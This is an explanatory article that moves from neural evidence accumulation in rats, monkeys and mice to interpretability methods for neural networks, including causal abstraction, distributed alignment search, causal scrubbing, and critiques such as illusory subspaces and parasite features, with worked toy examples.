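The fits to choices alone did not show these differences, since λ did not differ significantly between the three groups of rats. Nearly all the noise in those fits came in with the clicks, whereas in the joint fits the total already varied a good deal before the first click, and more noise built up continuously. DePasquale and colleagues suggest that this extra noise averages out across the brain before it can affect behaviour.

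Regions that accumulate imperfectly could together produce nearly perfect accumulation. Half a second after a click, its effect is 61 per cent of the original in a total with λ = −1 and 165 per cent in one with λ = +1. The average is 113 per cent, closer than either to the 100 per cent of perfect accumulation. It would therefore be a mistake to reject both regions because neither alone matched the animal's behaviour.

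The joint fit is limited because each region's data came from different rats, and one rat supplied 38 of the 48 striatal neurons. Each fit also assumes that the region's own total determines the choice, which can't be literally true of all three regions. An earlier analysis of the same frontal recordings reached a different conclusion, that the neurons signal which side is ahead but not by how much. The lead rarely changes sides in this task, so the two accounts predict very similar activity.

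An earlier silencing experiment gives the frontal result some independent support. Silencing the frontal orienting fields made rats' choices leakier, as expected if that region favours early clicks. By contrast, Katz and colleagues note that silencing the rat's posterior parietal cortex left its decisions unaffected, although neurons there also track accumulated evidence.

### Where the total is, and in what form

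The evidence now supports the view that when a monkey decides where to look, groups of LIP neurons carry a running total that behaves like the one in the drift-diffusion model, LIP normally contributes to the choice, and the superior colliculus helps to end the decision. The evidence is against LIP being indispensable, and it has not established that LIP computes the total rather than receiving it from other areas.

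The total also doesn't belong to a fixed set of cells. So and Shadlen (2022), in *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, had monkeys move their eyes partway through a decision, which changes which neurons' response fields cover the target. The evolving decision moved from the neurons that had been carrying it to those that would be active after the eye movement, so an experimenter who recorded only one of the original neurons would have seen the total disappear.

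The form of the representation may also depend on what the animal has to do. In most LIP experiments, the monkey uses one eye movement to report both that it has decided and what it has decided. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, trained monkeys to report these separately and concluded that LIP then represents the decision in distinct but coordinated ways. A single number therefore sufficed in the standard task perhaps partly because of how the monkeys had to report their decisions.

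In mice, neural activity can represent the total without ramping. Brown, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences*, analysed 14,247 neurons from four brain regions, recorded while mice ran down a virtual corridor and counted towers on each side. The neurons fired briefly, one after another, so any total had to pass along the sequence. In the neocortex, most neurons that tracked the evidence fired more the more strongly the evidence favoured one side. In the hippocampus, they tended to fire only within a narrow range of totals. Brown and colleagues built a circuit model for each pattern, and both circuits accumulate evidence. Drift-diffusion describes what the two circuits have in common, but anyone who claims that a particular region implements it also has to specify how that region's activity translates into the total.

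## Exchanging the values of inner variables: causal abstraction

Silencing LIP could not show which variable its neurons carry, but the drift-diffusion model makes a more specific prediction. Suppose the total slightly favours left on one trial and strongly favours right on another. If an experimenter could interrupt the first trial and put the LIP neurons into the state they had on the second, the monkey should soon choose right. Nobody can control a brain that precisely, but this exchange is easy in an artificial network. Researchers call the input they interrupt the base and the input that supplies the new value the source.

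The pairs task shows why exchanging values tests more than silencing does. Suppose a network answers all sixteen inputs correctly, but only eight when a researcher sets one of its units to zero. The unit might hold "pair 2 same", as in the circuit, or it might hold only the last digit, A4, in a network that counts ones. Fixing either value at zero makes eight answers wrong.

To tell these apart, the researcher can run the base 00 00 and give the unit the value it takes during the source 00 11. The two digits of the second pair match in both inputs, so if the unit holds "pair 2 same", its value stays the same and the network still answers yes. If the unit holds A4, its value changes from 0 to 1, and the network answers no, as it would to 00 01. The network gives the answer the circuit predicts on all 256 combinations of base and source if the unit holds "pair 2 same", but on only 128 if it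 holds A4. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make the general point that silencing can show whether a network uses a concept but not how.

### Causal models and interventions

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers describe both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. The circuit's seven variables are the four digits, B1, B2 and C. A neural network has one variable for each unit. Running a model means working through the mechanisms from the inputs to the output.

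An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. The simplest kind replaces a mechanism with a constant. If a researcher holds B2 at 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, but C still depends on B2. An interchange intervention does this with a constant taken from a run on another input. Other interventions replace a mechanism with a new rule, such as one that makes B2 equal to 1 only when A3 and A4 are both 1.

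Causal abstraction holds between a detailed system and a simpler model when matching interventions on both have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition, which they trace to work by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L | The detailed, "low-level" system | A neural network |
| H | The simpler, "high-level" model | The circuit |
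| i | An intervention on the system | Put two units into a chosen state |
| L_i | The system after that intervention | The network with the two units held there |
| Run | The values of all the variables once the model has run | Every unit's activity, including the output |
| τ | The alignment map, which translates the system's states into values of the model's variables | "These two units are equal" becomes "B2 = 1" |
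| ω | The map that translates interventions on the system into interventions on the model | "Hold these two units equal" becomes "hold B2 at 1" |

The left side is what you get from intervening on the system, letting it run, and translating the result. The right side is what you get from translating the intervention, making it in the model, and running the model. The two must match for every intervention that ω translates. Presenting an input is also an intervention, because it sets the input variables, so the condition requires a perfect behavioural fit as well as a match under the other interventions.

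The condition alone allows some very tangled alignment maps. Constructive abstraction is stricter: each variable of the model has its own group of units, the groups don't overlap, and a separate rule translates each group's state into the variable's value. The map ignores any units left over. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They illustrate merging values with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks because a target is crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

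### A network worked by hand

The circuit is a constructive abstraction of the small network from Geiger, Harding and Icard in which two units together stand for "pair 1 same". The network has thirteen units: four inputs (X1 to X4), two layers of four units each (labelled U and V here), and one output (Y). ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise.

- U1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and U2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
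- U3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and U4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- V1 = ReLU(U1 + U2 − U3 − U4) and V2 = ReLU(U3 + U4 − U1 − U2)
- V3 = U1 + U2 and V4 = U3 + U4
- Y = ReLU(V1 + V2 − 0.99 V3 − 0.99 V4)

U1 + U2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and U3 + U4 does the same for the second pair. V1 + V2 is 1 only when exactly one pair matches. If both pairs match, all these units are 0 and so is the output. If neither matches, the output unit receives 0 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If exactly one matches, it receives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. An output of 0 therefore means yes, and a positive output means no.

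The alignment maps U1 and U2 to B1, and U3 and U4 to B2. Equal outputs mean "same". The V units have no counterpart in the circuit.

The table shows an interchange intervention on this network, with 01 11 as the base and 00 10 as the source.

| Run | U1, U2 | U3, U4 | V1, V2, V3, V4 | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 01 11 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source 00 10 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
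| Base, with U3 and U4 from the source | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

In the circuit, the base gives B1 = 0 and the source gives B2 = 0. These values are equal, so the circuit also predicts yes. Neither input produces this answer by itself, so the match is hard to explain unless the units hold the variable. Silencing U3 and U4 would have had no effect on this base, because both were already at 0, which is this network's code for "same".

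An exchange also keeps the units within the states they normally take, and the alignment may hold only in those states. For example, no input sets both U3 and U4 to 1. If a researcher does so, the two units are equal and should count as "same". But when the first pair matches, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs no where the circuit outputs yes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the alignment map undefined for states that no input produces.

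### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a graded measure, such as interchange-intervention accuracy. This is the share of exchanges after which the system's output is what the model predicts. It is 100 per cent for the thirteen-unit network, because the output depends only on whether each pair matches. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked a larger hand-built network by computer. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. The network agreed with the circuit in every case.

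If the base and the source are the same input, the exchange changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Many exchanges between different inputs are almost as easy to pass. In the pairs task, half of all sources have the same value of "pair 2 same" as the base, so the circuit predicts no change for them. Units that do nothing would therefore score 50 per cent, and a score of 60 is only ten points better. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application to language networks, concentrated on pairs of inputs for which the exchange produces a different output. This is a good precaution because it keeps the easy cases from inflating the result.

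### Looking along other directions

Constructive abstraction assumes that each variable has its own group of units, but training gives a network no reason to be so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that has two inputs and answers true only if both are true. Its hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

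- unit 1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input
- unit 2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The network answers true if the sum of the two units is above 1.8. The algorithm being tested keeps the two inputs in separate variables and then combines them. If the base is (false, true), the source is (true, true), and the researcher replaces the first input's variable in the base with its value from the source, the algorithm's output should be true.

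| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (false, true) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (true, true) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base, with unit 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base, with the first rotated coordinate from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Exchanging unit 1 gives the wrong answer because each unit carries part of both inputs. But the researcher can rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, so that the first coordinate equals the first input and the second coordinate equals the second input. The base is then (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Undoing the rotation gives unit values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network then outputs true.

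A reversible re-description like this is called a translation. It doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it changes what counts as a part. Abstraction after translation holds when the model is a constructive abstraction of the re-described system. In the example, an analyst who looked only at single units would have wrongly concluded that the network has no separate record of its inputs.

### Distributed alignment search

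Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with a procedure called distributed alignment search:

1. Choose an algorithm that solves the task, a layer of the trained network, and the number of coordinates to allow for each inner variable.
2. Generate examples, each with a base, one or more sources and the variables to exchange. Run the algorithm with that exchange and record its answer as the target.
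3. Start with an arbitrary rotation R. Run the network on the base and the source, and rotate the layer's activity in both runs.
4. Replace the base's chosen coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's answer with the target, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
6. Repeat over many examples, then score the final rotation on pairs it was not fitted to.

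Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula, in which h is the layer's activity:

new h = R⁻¹(K R h_base + S R h_source)

S keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, and K keeps all the others. The search resembles training a probe, which only has to read a variable from the activity. In this search, however, exchanging the values of the chosen coordinates has to change the network's behavior as the algorithm predicts.

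Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on the pairs task, in which the objects were random vectors. The network answered correctly on every test input. The table gives interchange-intervention accuracies for the circuit, with both "pair 1 same" and "pair 2 same" as inner variables.

| Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of 16 units, 1 coordinate per variable | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
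| Rotation of 16 units, 8 coordinates per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Rotation of 32 units, 16 coordinates per variable | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Best groups of neurons found by search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Groups of neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, a rotation matched the circuit perfectly, while groups of neurons matched it poorly. Scores in the later layers were near chance, probably because the network had already combined the two comparisons into an answer.

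The failure of neuron groups is less conclusive than the success of the rotation, because the search tried only 32 alignments, all using blocks of neighbouring neurons. The search was limited because trying every group would have taken about 19 years. Learning the rotation took about eight minutes. The rotation's published scores are for the data used to fit it, although the researchers also set aside 19,200 pairs for testing. Overfitting is unlikely to explain these scores, since a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable numbers and the fitting used 640,000 examples.

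Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested other algorithms that solve the task. One keeps the first object as its only inner variable and does all the comparing in the last step. It never scored above 0.55. Another keeps only "pair 1 same", and scored up to 0.99. This second algorithm is compatible with the full circuit, because any system that implements the full circuit also implements the version with "pair 2 same" left out.

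As a check, they ran the search on untrained networks, which perform at chance. The search could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there were so many random directions to exploit. A score from a large layer therefore needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network of the same size, just as a probe's accuracy does.

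### A perfect score for a variable the network had not computed

The second experiment in the same paper shows that even a perfect score needs careful interpretation. The network was BERT, a language model, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, talking to someone in a taxi entails talking to someone in a car. The algorithm's two inner variables are whether the first word entails the second and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, a rotation with 256 coordinates for each variable scored 1.00.

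Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied a further rotation to the coordinates for "the first word entails the second". This split the coordinates into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network had stored the two words together at that point, and their relation could be worked out from the pair.

The same thing can happen in the pairs task. If a layer merely copies A3 and A4, a researcher who exchanges both copies at once will get the answer the circuit predicts for exchanging "pair 2 same", on every base and source, even though the network has not yet compared the two digits. A perfect score shows that the exchanged part determines the variable and that the rest of the network uses it accordingly. To show that the network has already computed the variable, the researcher must also try to break the part down into its ingredients. This attempt failed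 in the network trained on the pairs task, with scores of about 0.5, which is good evidence that its first layer compares the objects.

### Larger models and their limits

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapted the search to Alpaca, a much larger language model, by having the procedure learn how many coordinates each variable needs instead of trying different numbers by hand. Researchers still use the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied a learned subspace to a Llama model and concluded that the model handles cyclic concepts, such as months, by ordinary base-10 addition.

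*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", since researchers first decide what algorithm to look for and then search for its place in the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that researchers must propose the algorithm before studying the network, and that the method works only for tasks with a complete algorithm to propose. The method therefore can't discover an algorithm that nobody has thought of, and it can't be used for tasks such as composing a good letter, because nobody can write down the steps. One benefit of proposing the algorithm first is that its predictions are fixed before anyone sees the results of the exchanges.

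### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a related test. It starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network correspond to which steps of a simpler computation. The researcher replaces the activity of each part with its activity on another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. For parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, the researcher uses activity from randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is right, these exchanges should leave the network's performance unchanged.

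For the base input 01 11, for example, U1 and U2 in the thirteen-unit network can take their state from any input whose first two digits differ, such as 10 00, while U3 and U4 take theirs from any input whose last two digits match, such as 01 00. The answer remains no, as it should.

Redwood Research prefers replacing a part's activity with its activity on another input to setting it to zero or to its average. The claim under test is usually that the part carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it. If a unit is always active at about the same level and later units rely on that level, setting it to zero would damage the network even though the unit carries no information about the input. Using the unit's activity on another input keeps the usual level and removes only the link to the present input.

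Causal scrubbing is a demanding test in that it makes replacements throughout the network at once, so a hypothesis that leaves out something important will usually fail. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that it uses the simpler model only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. It therefore doesn't test whether changing a variable changes the output as the model predicts. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. The two methods are complementary, because causal scrubbing checks that supposedly irrelevant differences don't affect the output, while causal abstraction checks that the relevant ones have the predicted effect.

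### What an imperfect score means

An accuracy below 100 per cent means that the model is at best an approximate abstraction of the system, but the accuracy alone is not enough to tell what is wrong. Two imaginary networks for the pairs task both score 75 per cent when a researcher exchanges "pair 2 same". The first follows the circuit but treats the pair 10 as a match. Its exchanges fail whenever the source's second pair is 10, which is a quarter of the time, and it also gives wrong answers in ordinary use. The second network always answers correctly in ordinary use, but it uses the exchanged units only when the base's first pair matches, and otherwise uses a copy of the value stored elsewhere. Exchanges therefore always succeed when the first pair matches and have no effect when it doesn't, which is the right result in half of those cases.

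When exchanges fail, it is useful to find out where. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs within which every exchange gives the predicted result, and uses the remaining inputs to improve the hypothesis. In the first imaginary network, this would single out the pair 10. In the second, it would separate the inputs by whether the first pair matches, which would point to the spare copy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes combining several simple models when no single one fits the network well.

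A score also depends on which exchanges the researcher tries, and the same paper notes that the theory does not specify which ones to try. An average over common inputs can hide a failure on rare ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues suggest that some uses, such as safety, may require a perfect match on particular inputs and tolerate errors on others. A researcher can report the largest discrepancy instead of the average. In large networks nobody can try every exchange, so the reported accuracy is an estimate from a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical methods for evaluating claims based on such estimates.

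### Implementation as abstraction after translation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use the mathematics to give an account of implementation. They propose that a system implements a computational model if the model is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation from a permitted class, which might contain only rotations, all linear maps, or every reversible function. The proposal makes precise an older idea, which they credit to David Chalmers among others, that a physical system implements a computation when the causal relations among its parts mirror those in the computation.

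Causal abstraction relates two causal models, so a claim about a physical object has to begin with a causal model of that object. This requirement is a serious obstacle for claims about brains, but not for claims about artificial networks, whose weights and connections are the causal model. A neuroscientist who says that LIP implements drift-diffusion has to specify which variables describe LIP, how they affect one another, and what it would mean to change one and leave the rest alone. Neuroscientists usually make such claims without specifying these things.

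Another of their examples shows how much the choice of permitted translations matters. A modified circuit for the pairs task has two inner variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 holds the final answer, computed directly from all four digits. The output copies D2. The second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2, so "pair 2 same" can be recovered even though nothing in the circuit seems to hold it. Replacing D2 with "D1 equals D2" is a reversible re-description that turns the modified circuit into the original one.

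If every translation is allowed, the modified circuit therefore implements the original. But changing D1 alone does not change its answer. To imitate setting "pair 1 same" to 0, an experimenter must fix D1 at 0 and also rewrite the rule for D2 so that it outputs yes when the second pair differs, which is closer to rebuilding the circuit than to changing a value inside it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this counts as implementation in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can still use the translation to control the machine through the original circuit's variables, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. The minimal sense is very weak, since Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted translations, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. *Parasite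 Features* (2026) raises a separate worry about abstractions that work through spurious pathways. An interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore evidence of implementation only if the researcher states which translations were allowed and gives a reason for allowing only those.

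## How freely a model may be mapped onto a system

Philosophers debated permissive mappings long before researchers trained alignment maps. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. John Searle similarly argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the steps of a word-processing program.

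The switch that lights a lamp when the number of ones so far is even shows how the argument works. On the input 1, 0, 1, the switch goes through the states even, odd, odd, even. Over the same period, a rock cools from 20.4 degrees to 20.3, 20.2 and 20.1. If "even" means 20.4 or 20.1 and "odd" means 20.3 or 20.2, the rock goes through the same states as the switch. Grouping the temperatures differently would match the rock to any other sequence of four states. If implementation requires no more than this, we learn nothing about a brain from the claim that it implements a model.

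Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the system must also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it didn't receive. The switch would have gone through even, odd, even, odd on the input 1, 1, 1, but the rock would have cooled as before. Chalmers also showed that this requirement is too weak by itself, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached can meet it for any automaton that takes no inputs. The clock supplies a new state at every moment, and each setting of the dial starts a different series of states, so there are always enough new states to label as needed.

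Chalmers therefore added a second requirement. The model's state must consist of several variables, each corresponding to its own part of the system, and the causal relations among the parts must match those among the variables. To implement the circuit for the pairs task, a system needs separate parts for "pair 1 same" and "pair 2 same", which a rock's temperature does not have, and a change to either part must affect the answer as it would in the circuit.

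### The problem returns in neural networks

Causal abstraction builds in both of Chalmers's requirements, but once it permits a translation, the researcher can choose what counts as a part. Sutter and colleagues exploited this freedom in their proof that unrestricted alignment maps can fit any network to any algorithm for its task. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. The proof makes five assumptions:

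- The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an endless one, as texts and digital images do.
- No two inputs put any layer of the network into the same state.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption excludes a network that keeps only a count of the ones, because 11 00 and 01 01 would leave it in the same state. Real networks seldom discard that much. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly gives different inputs different internal states, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a network trained on the pairs task, and no two produced the same internal state.

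If each input puts a layer in a different state, a single number can record which input the network received. The proof constructs a map in which every coordinate holds such a number. Suppose the algorithm has one inner variable, "pair 2 same", and the map has two coordinates, each holding the four input digits read as a binary number. The table shows what happens when a researcher exchanges the coordinate assigned to the variable.

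| Run | Coordinate for "pair 2 same" | Other coordinate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 01 11 | 7 | 7 | no |
| Source 00 10 | 2 | 2 | no |
| Base, with the first coordinate from the source | 2 | 7 | yes |

No input produces the combination of 2 and 7, so the map can translate it into any unused state of the layer. It uses a state that makes the network output yes, because the circuit predicts yes. There are 240 such mixed combinations, and the map can store the right answer for each one. The network only supplies states that lead to yes or no. The map is a lookup table with 240 rows, and it performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

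### What happens when researchers train such maps

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks, and compared them with rotations. On a network trained for the pairs task, rotations matched the full circuit well in the first layer and much worse in the third, as in the earlier experiments with distributed alignment search. The flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in all three layers. So the apparent finding that the network holds the two comparisons early and has merged them by the end depends on restricting the maps to rotations.

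The flexible maps also worked on untrained networks. A network with random weights reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent on the pairs task, against 50 per cent for guessing. A second task used the Pythia family of language models. The model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. Flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly weighted models of every size.

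These untrained models can't do the tasks, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, and a researcher who checked their ordinary answers would reject the claim of implementation. The result matters because the same kind of map also gives trained models a near-perfect score. The largest model tested (410 million parameters) began to learn the names task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, so the map's score was useless as evidence that the model had learned the algorithm.

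Geiger and colleagues write that these maps proved "strikingly difficult" to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. The experiments support this for only one of the algorithms tested, which stores just the first object of the pairs task and whose score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The flexible maps learned the full circuit, the version with only "pair 1 same", and the algorithm for the names task.

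The one failure shows that the difficulty of learning a map can be evidence about a network, even when the existence of a map is not. With 1,280,000 training examples, the map for the first-object algorithm scored no more than 0.55 even on the examples used to fit it. With only 1,000 examples it scored above 0.99 on them, so it could memorise a small set but probably lacked the capacity for a large one. In the network's third layer, the closest states were about 45 times closer together when their inputs gave the same results on both comparisons than when they did not, whereas for the raw inputs the ratio was about two. Training had pushed together the states for inputs that the circuit treats alike, which left the identity of the first object present but very hard to extract.

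### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Ruling out elaborate maps still leaves more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

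First, they cut out units and connections in every possible combination and kept the subnetworks that still computed the function perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read each remaining unit as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect subnetworks with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total. Second, they took two algorithms and tested every group of units by interchange intervention. They found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

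Another of their networks shows why there are so many readings. One unit has three levels of activity: lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. A researcher who sets the threshold for 1 just above the lowest level will read the unit as "not both inputs are 1". If the threshold is just above the middle level, the researcher will read it as "exactly one input is 1", which is already the network's final answer. Other readings differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary use. The total of 45,543 therefore overstates the number of real disagreements about how the network works, though many remain.

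For that second network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for the function up to a certain depth, and only four aligned perfectly. An interchange test on groups of units can thus rule out most candidate formulas and still leave more than one.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first search and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left fewer units idle, but going beyond about four functions brought no further reduction. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

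### Illusory subspaces

Exchanges along a direction that combines several units are also disputed. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such an exchange can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use that direction. They called this an interpretability illusion.

One example is a network with three hidden units that receives a number x and has to output the same number. Unit h₁ holds x, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit h₂ feeds into the output but is 0 for every input. Unit h₃ also holds x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₃ alone normally supplies the value x. A researcher describes h₁ and h₂ by their sum and difference, and exchanges only the sum.

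| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Sum h₁ + h₂ | Difference h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, with the sum from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The exchange takes the value of x from a unit with no influence and uses it to activate a unit that is normally inactive. This changes the output to exactly 5, as would happen if the sum carried x through the network.

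Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that there is nothing inherently wrong with an exchange that affects activity the later layers ignore. For example, a different network might store x in two units and read only the second. Exchanging the sum of the two units changes both, and half of that change has no effect, but the sum still tracks the number that the network uses. They also argued that an explanation found by alignment search still lets a researcher predict and control the output, which may be its only purpose.

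Wu and colleagues are right that the ignored part is not the problem. The two networks differ in what the exchange does to the part that matters. In the three-unit network, it sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces, whereas in the other network it leaves both units in a state that an ordinary input would cause. Exchanging whole units keeps each one within its usual range, but exchanging a direction may not, so the researcher has to check.

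### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features* (2026), Denis Sutter, Qing Yao, Sasha Boguraev and colleagues describe a false match that can pass this check. What they call a parasite feature arises when a map joins two causally unrelated directions in a network's activity, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that affects the output.

Their first example uses a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a masculine subject calls for a singular verb and a feminine subject for a plural one. English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so a competent language model predicts a singular verb after both "the man" and "the woman".

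A simplified model has two numbers in the relevant layer. The first, *g*, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The second, *n*, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model's verb depends only on *n*. The map uses the coordinates *p* = *g* and *q* = *n* − *g* for the same layer, so *n* = *p* + *q*. The researcher exchanges *p*.

| Run | *g* | *n* | *p* | *q* | Verb |
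|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | singular |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | singular |
| Base, with *p* from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | plural |

The exchange makes the verb plural, and the opposite exchange, with "the woman" as the base, leaves it singular. The false hypothesis predicts both results. The final state in the table is the one the model normally has for "the women", so a search for abnormal states would find nothing wrong.

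The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always do this if the inputs are sufficiently well separated. The map has to amplify the difference between the two classes enough to move the layer across the boundary between the two outputs. It also amplifies differences within each class, so these must be small enough not to move the layer across the boundary too. A similar theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

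The researchers then looked for the gender feature in Pythia-1B, a real language model. They used a map that rotates the layer and then linearly changes two of its coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Exchanges through this map strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, more than a rotation alone could. Nobody would propose this feature, and the model's ordinary answers refute it.

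The second example is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the carried 1 as a separate variable. If so, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find this variable. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, with its best results in layer 20.

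To see what the map captured, the researchers moved the layer's state around the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded the answers. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten when the state moved along the perpendicular diagonal. For a variable the model really uses, such as whether the subject is singular or plural in ordinary subject-verb agreement, each input lay in the region that produced its own output.

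They also deleted the whole plane from the model's activity. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after deleting random planes. If the last digits are random, 45 per cent of additions involve a carry, so a model that depended on this plane for the carry should have lost far more accuracy. In a further test, they could use the same distinction between carry and no carry to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry variable would not be expected to do.

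The case against the carry feature is good but less certain than the case against the gender feature. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English, but a carry should change the tens digit, so the case against the carry feature depends on the geometry and the deletion. The paper doesn't formally define when two directions are causally unrelated, and it acknowledges that language models can compensate for deleted parts. Finding a parasite also doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since the model may store the carry in a form that a linear map can't recover.

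### The case for tolerating several explanations

Some researchers would accept many of these alignments. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to support prediction, control or decisions, and does not have to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Geiger and colleagues suggest that even the theorem about mapping any algorithm onto any network can be read as a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of whichever algorithm one prefers.

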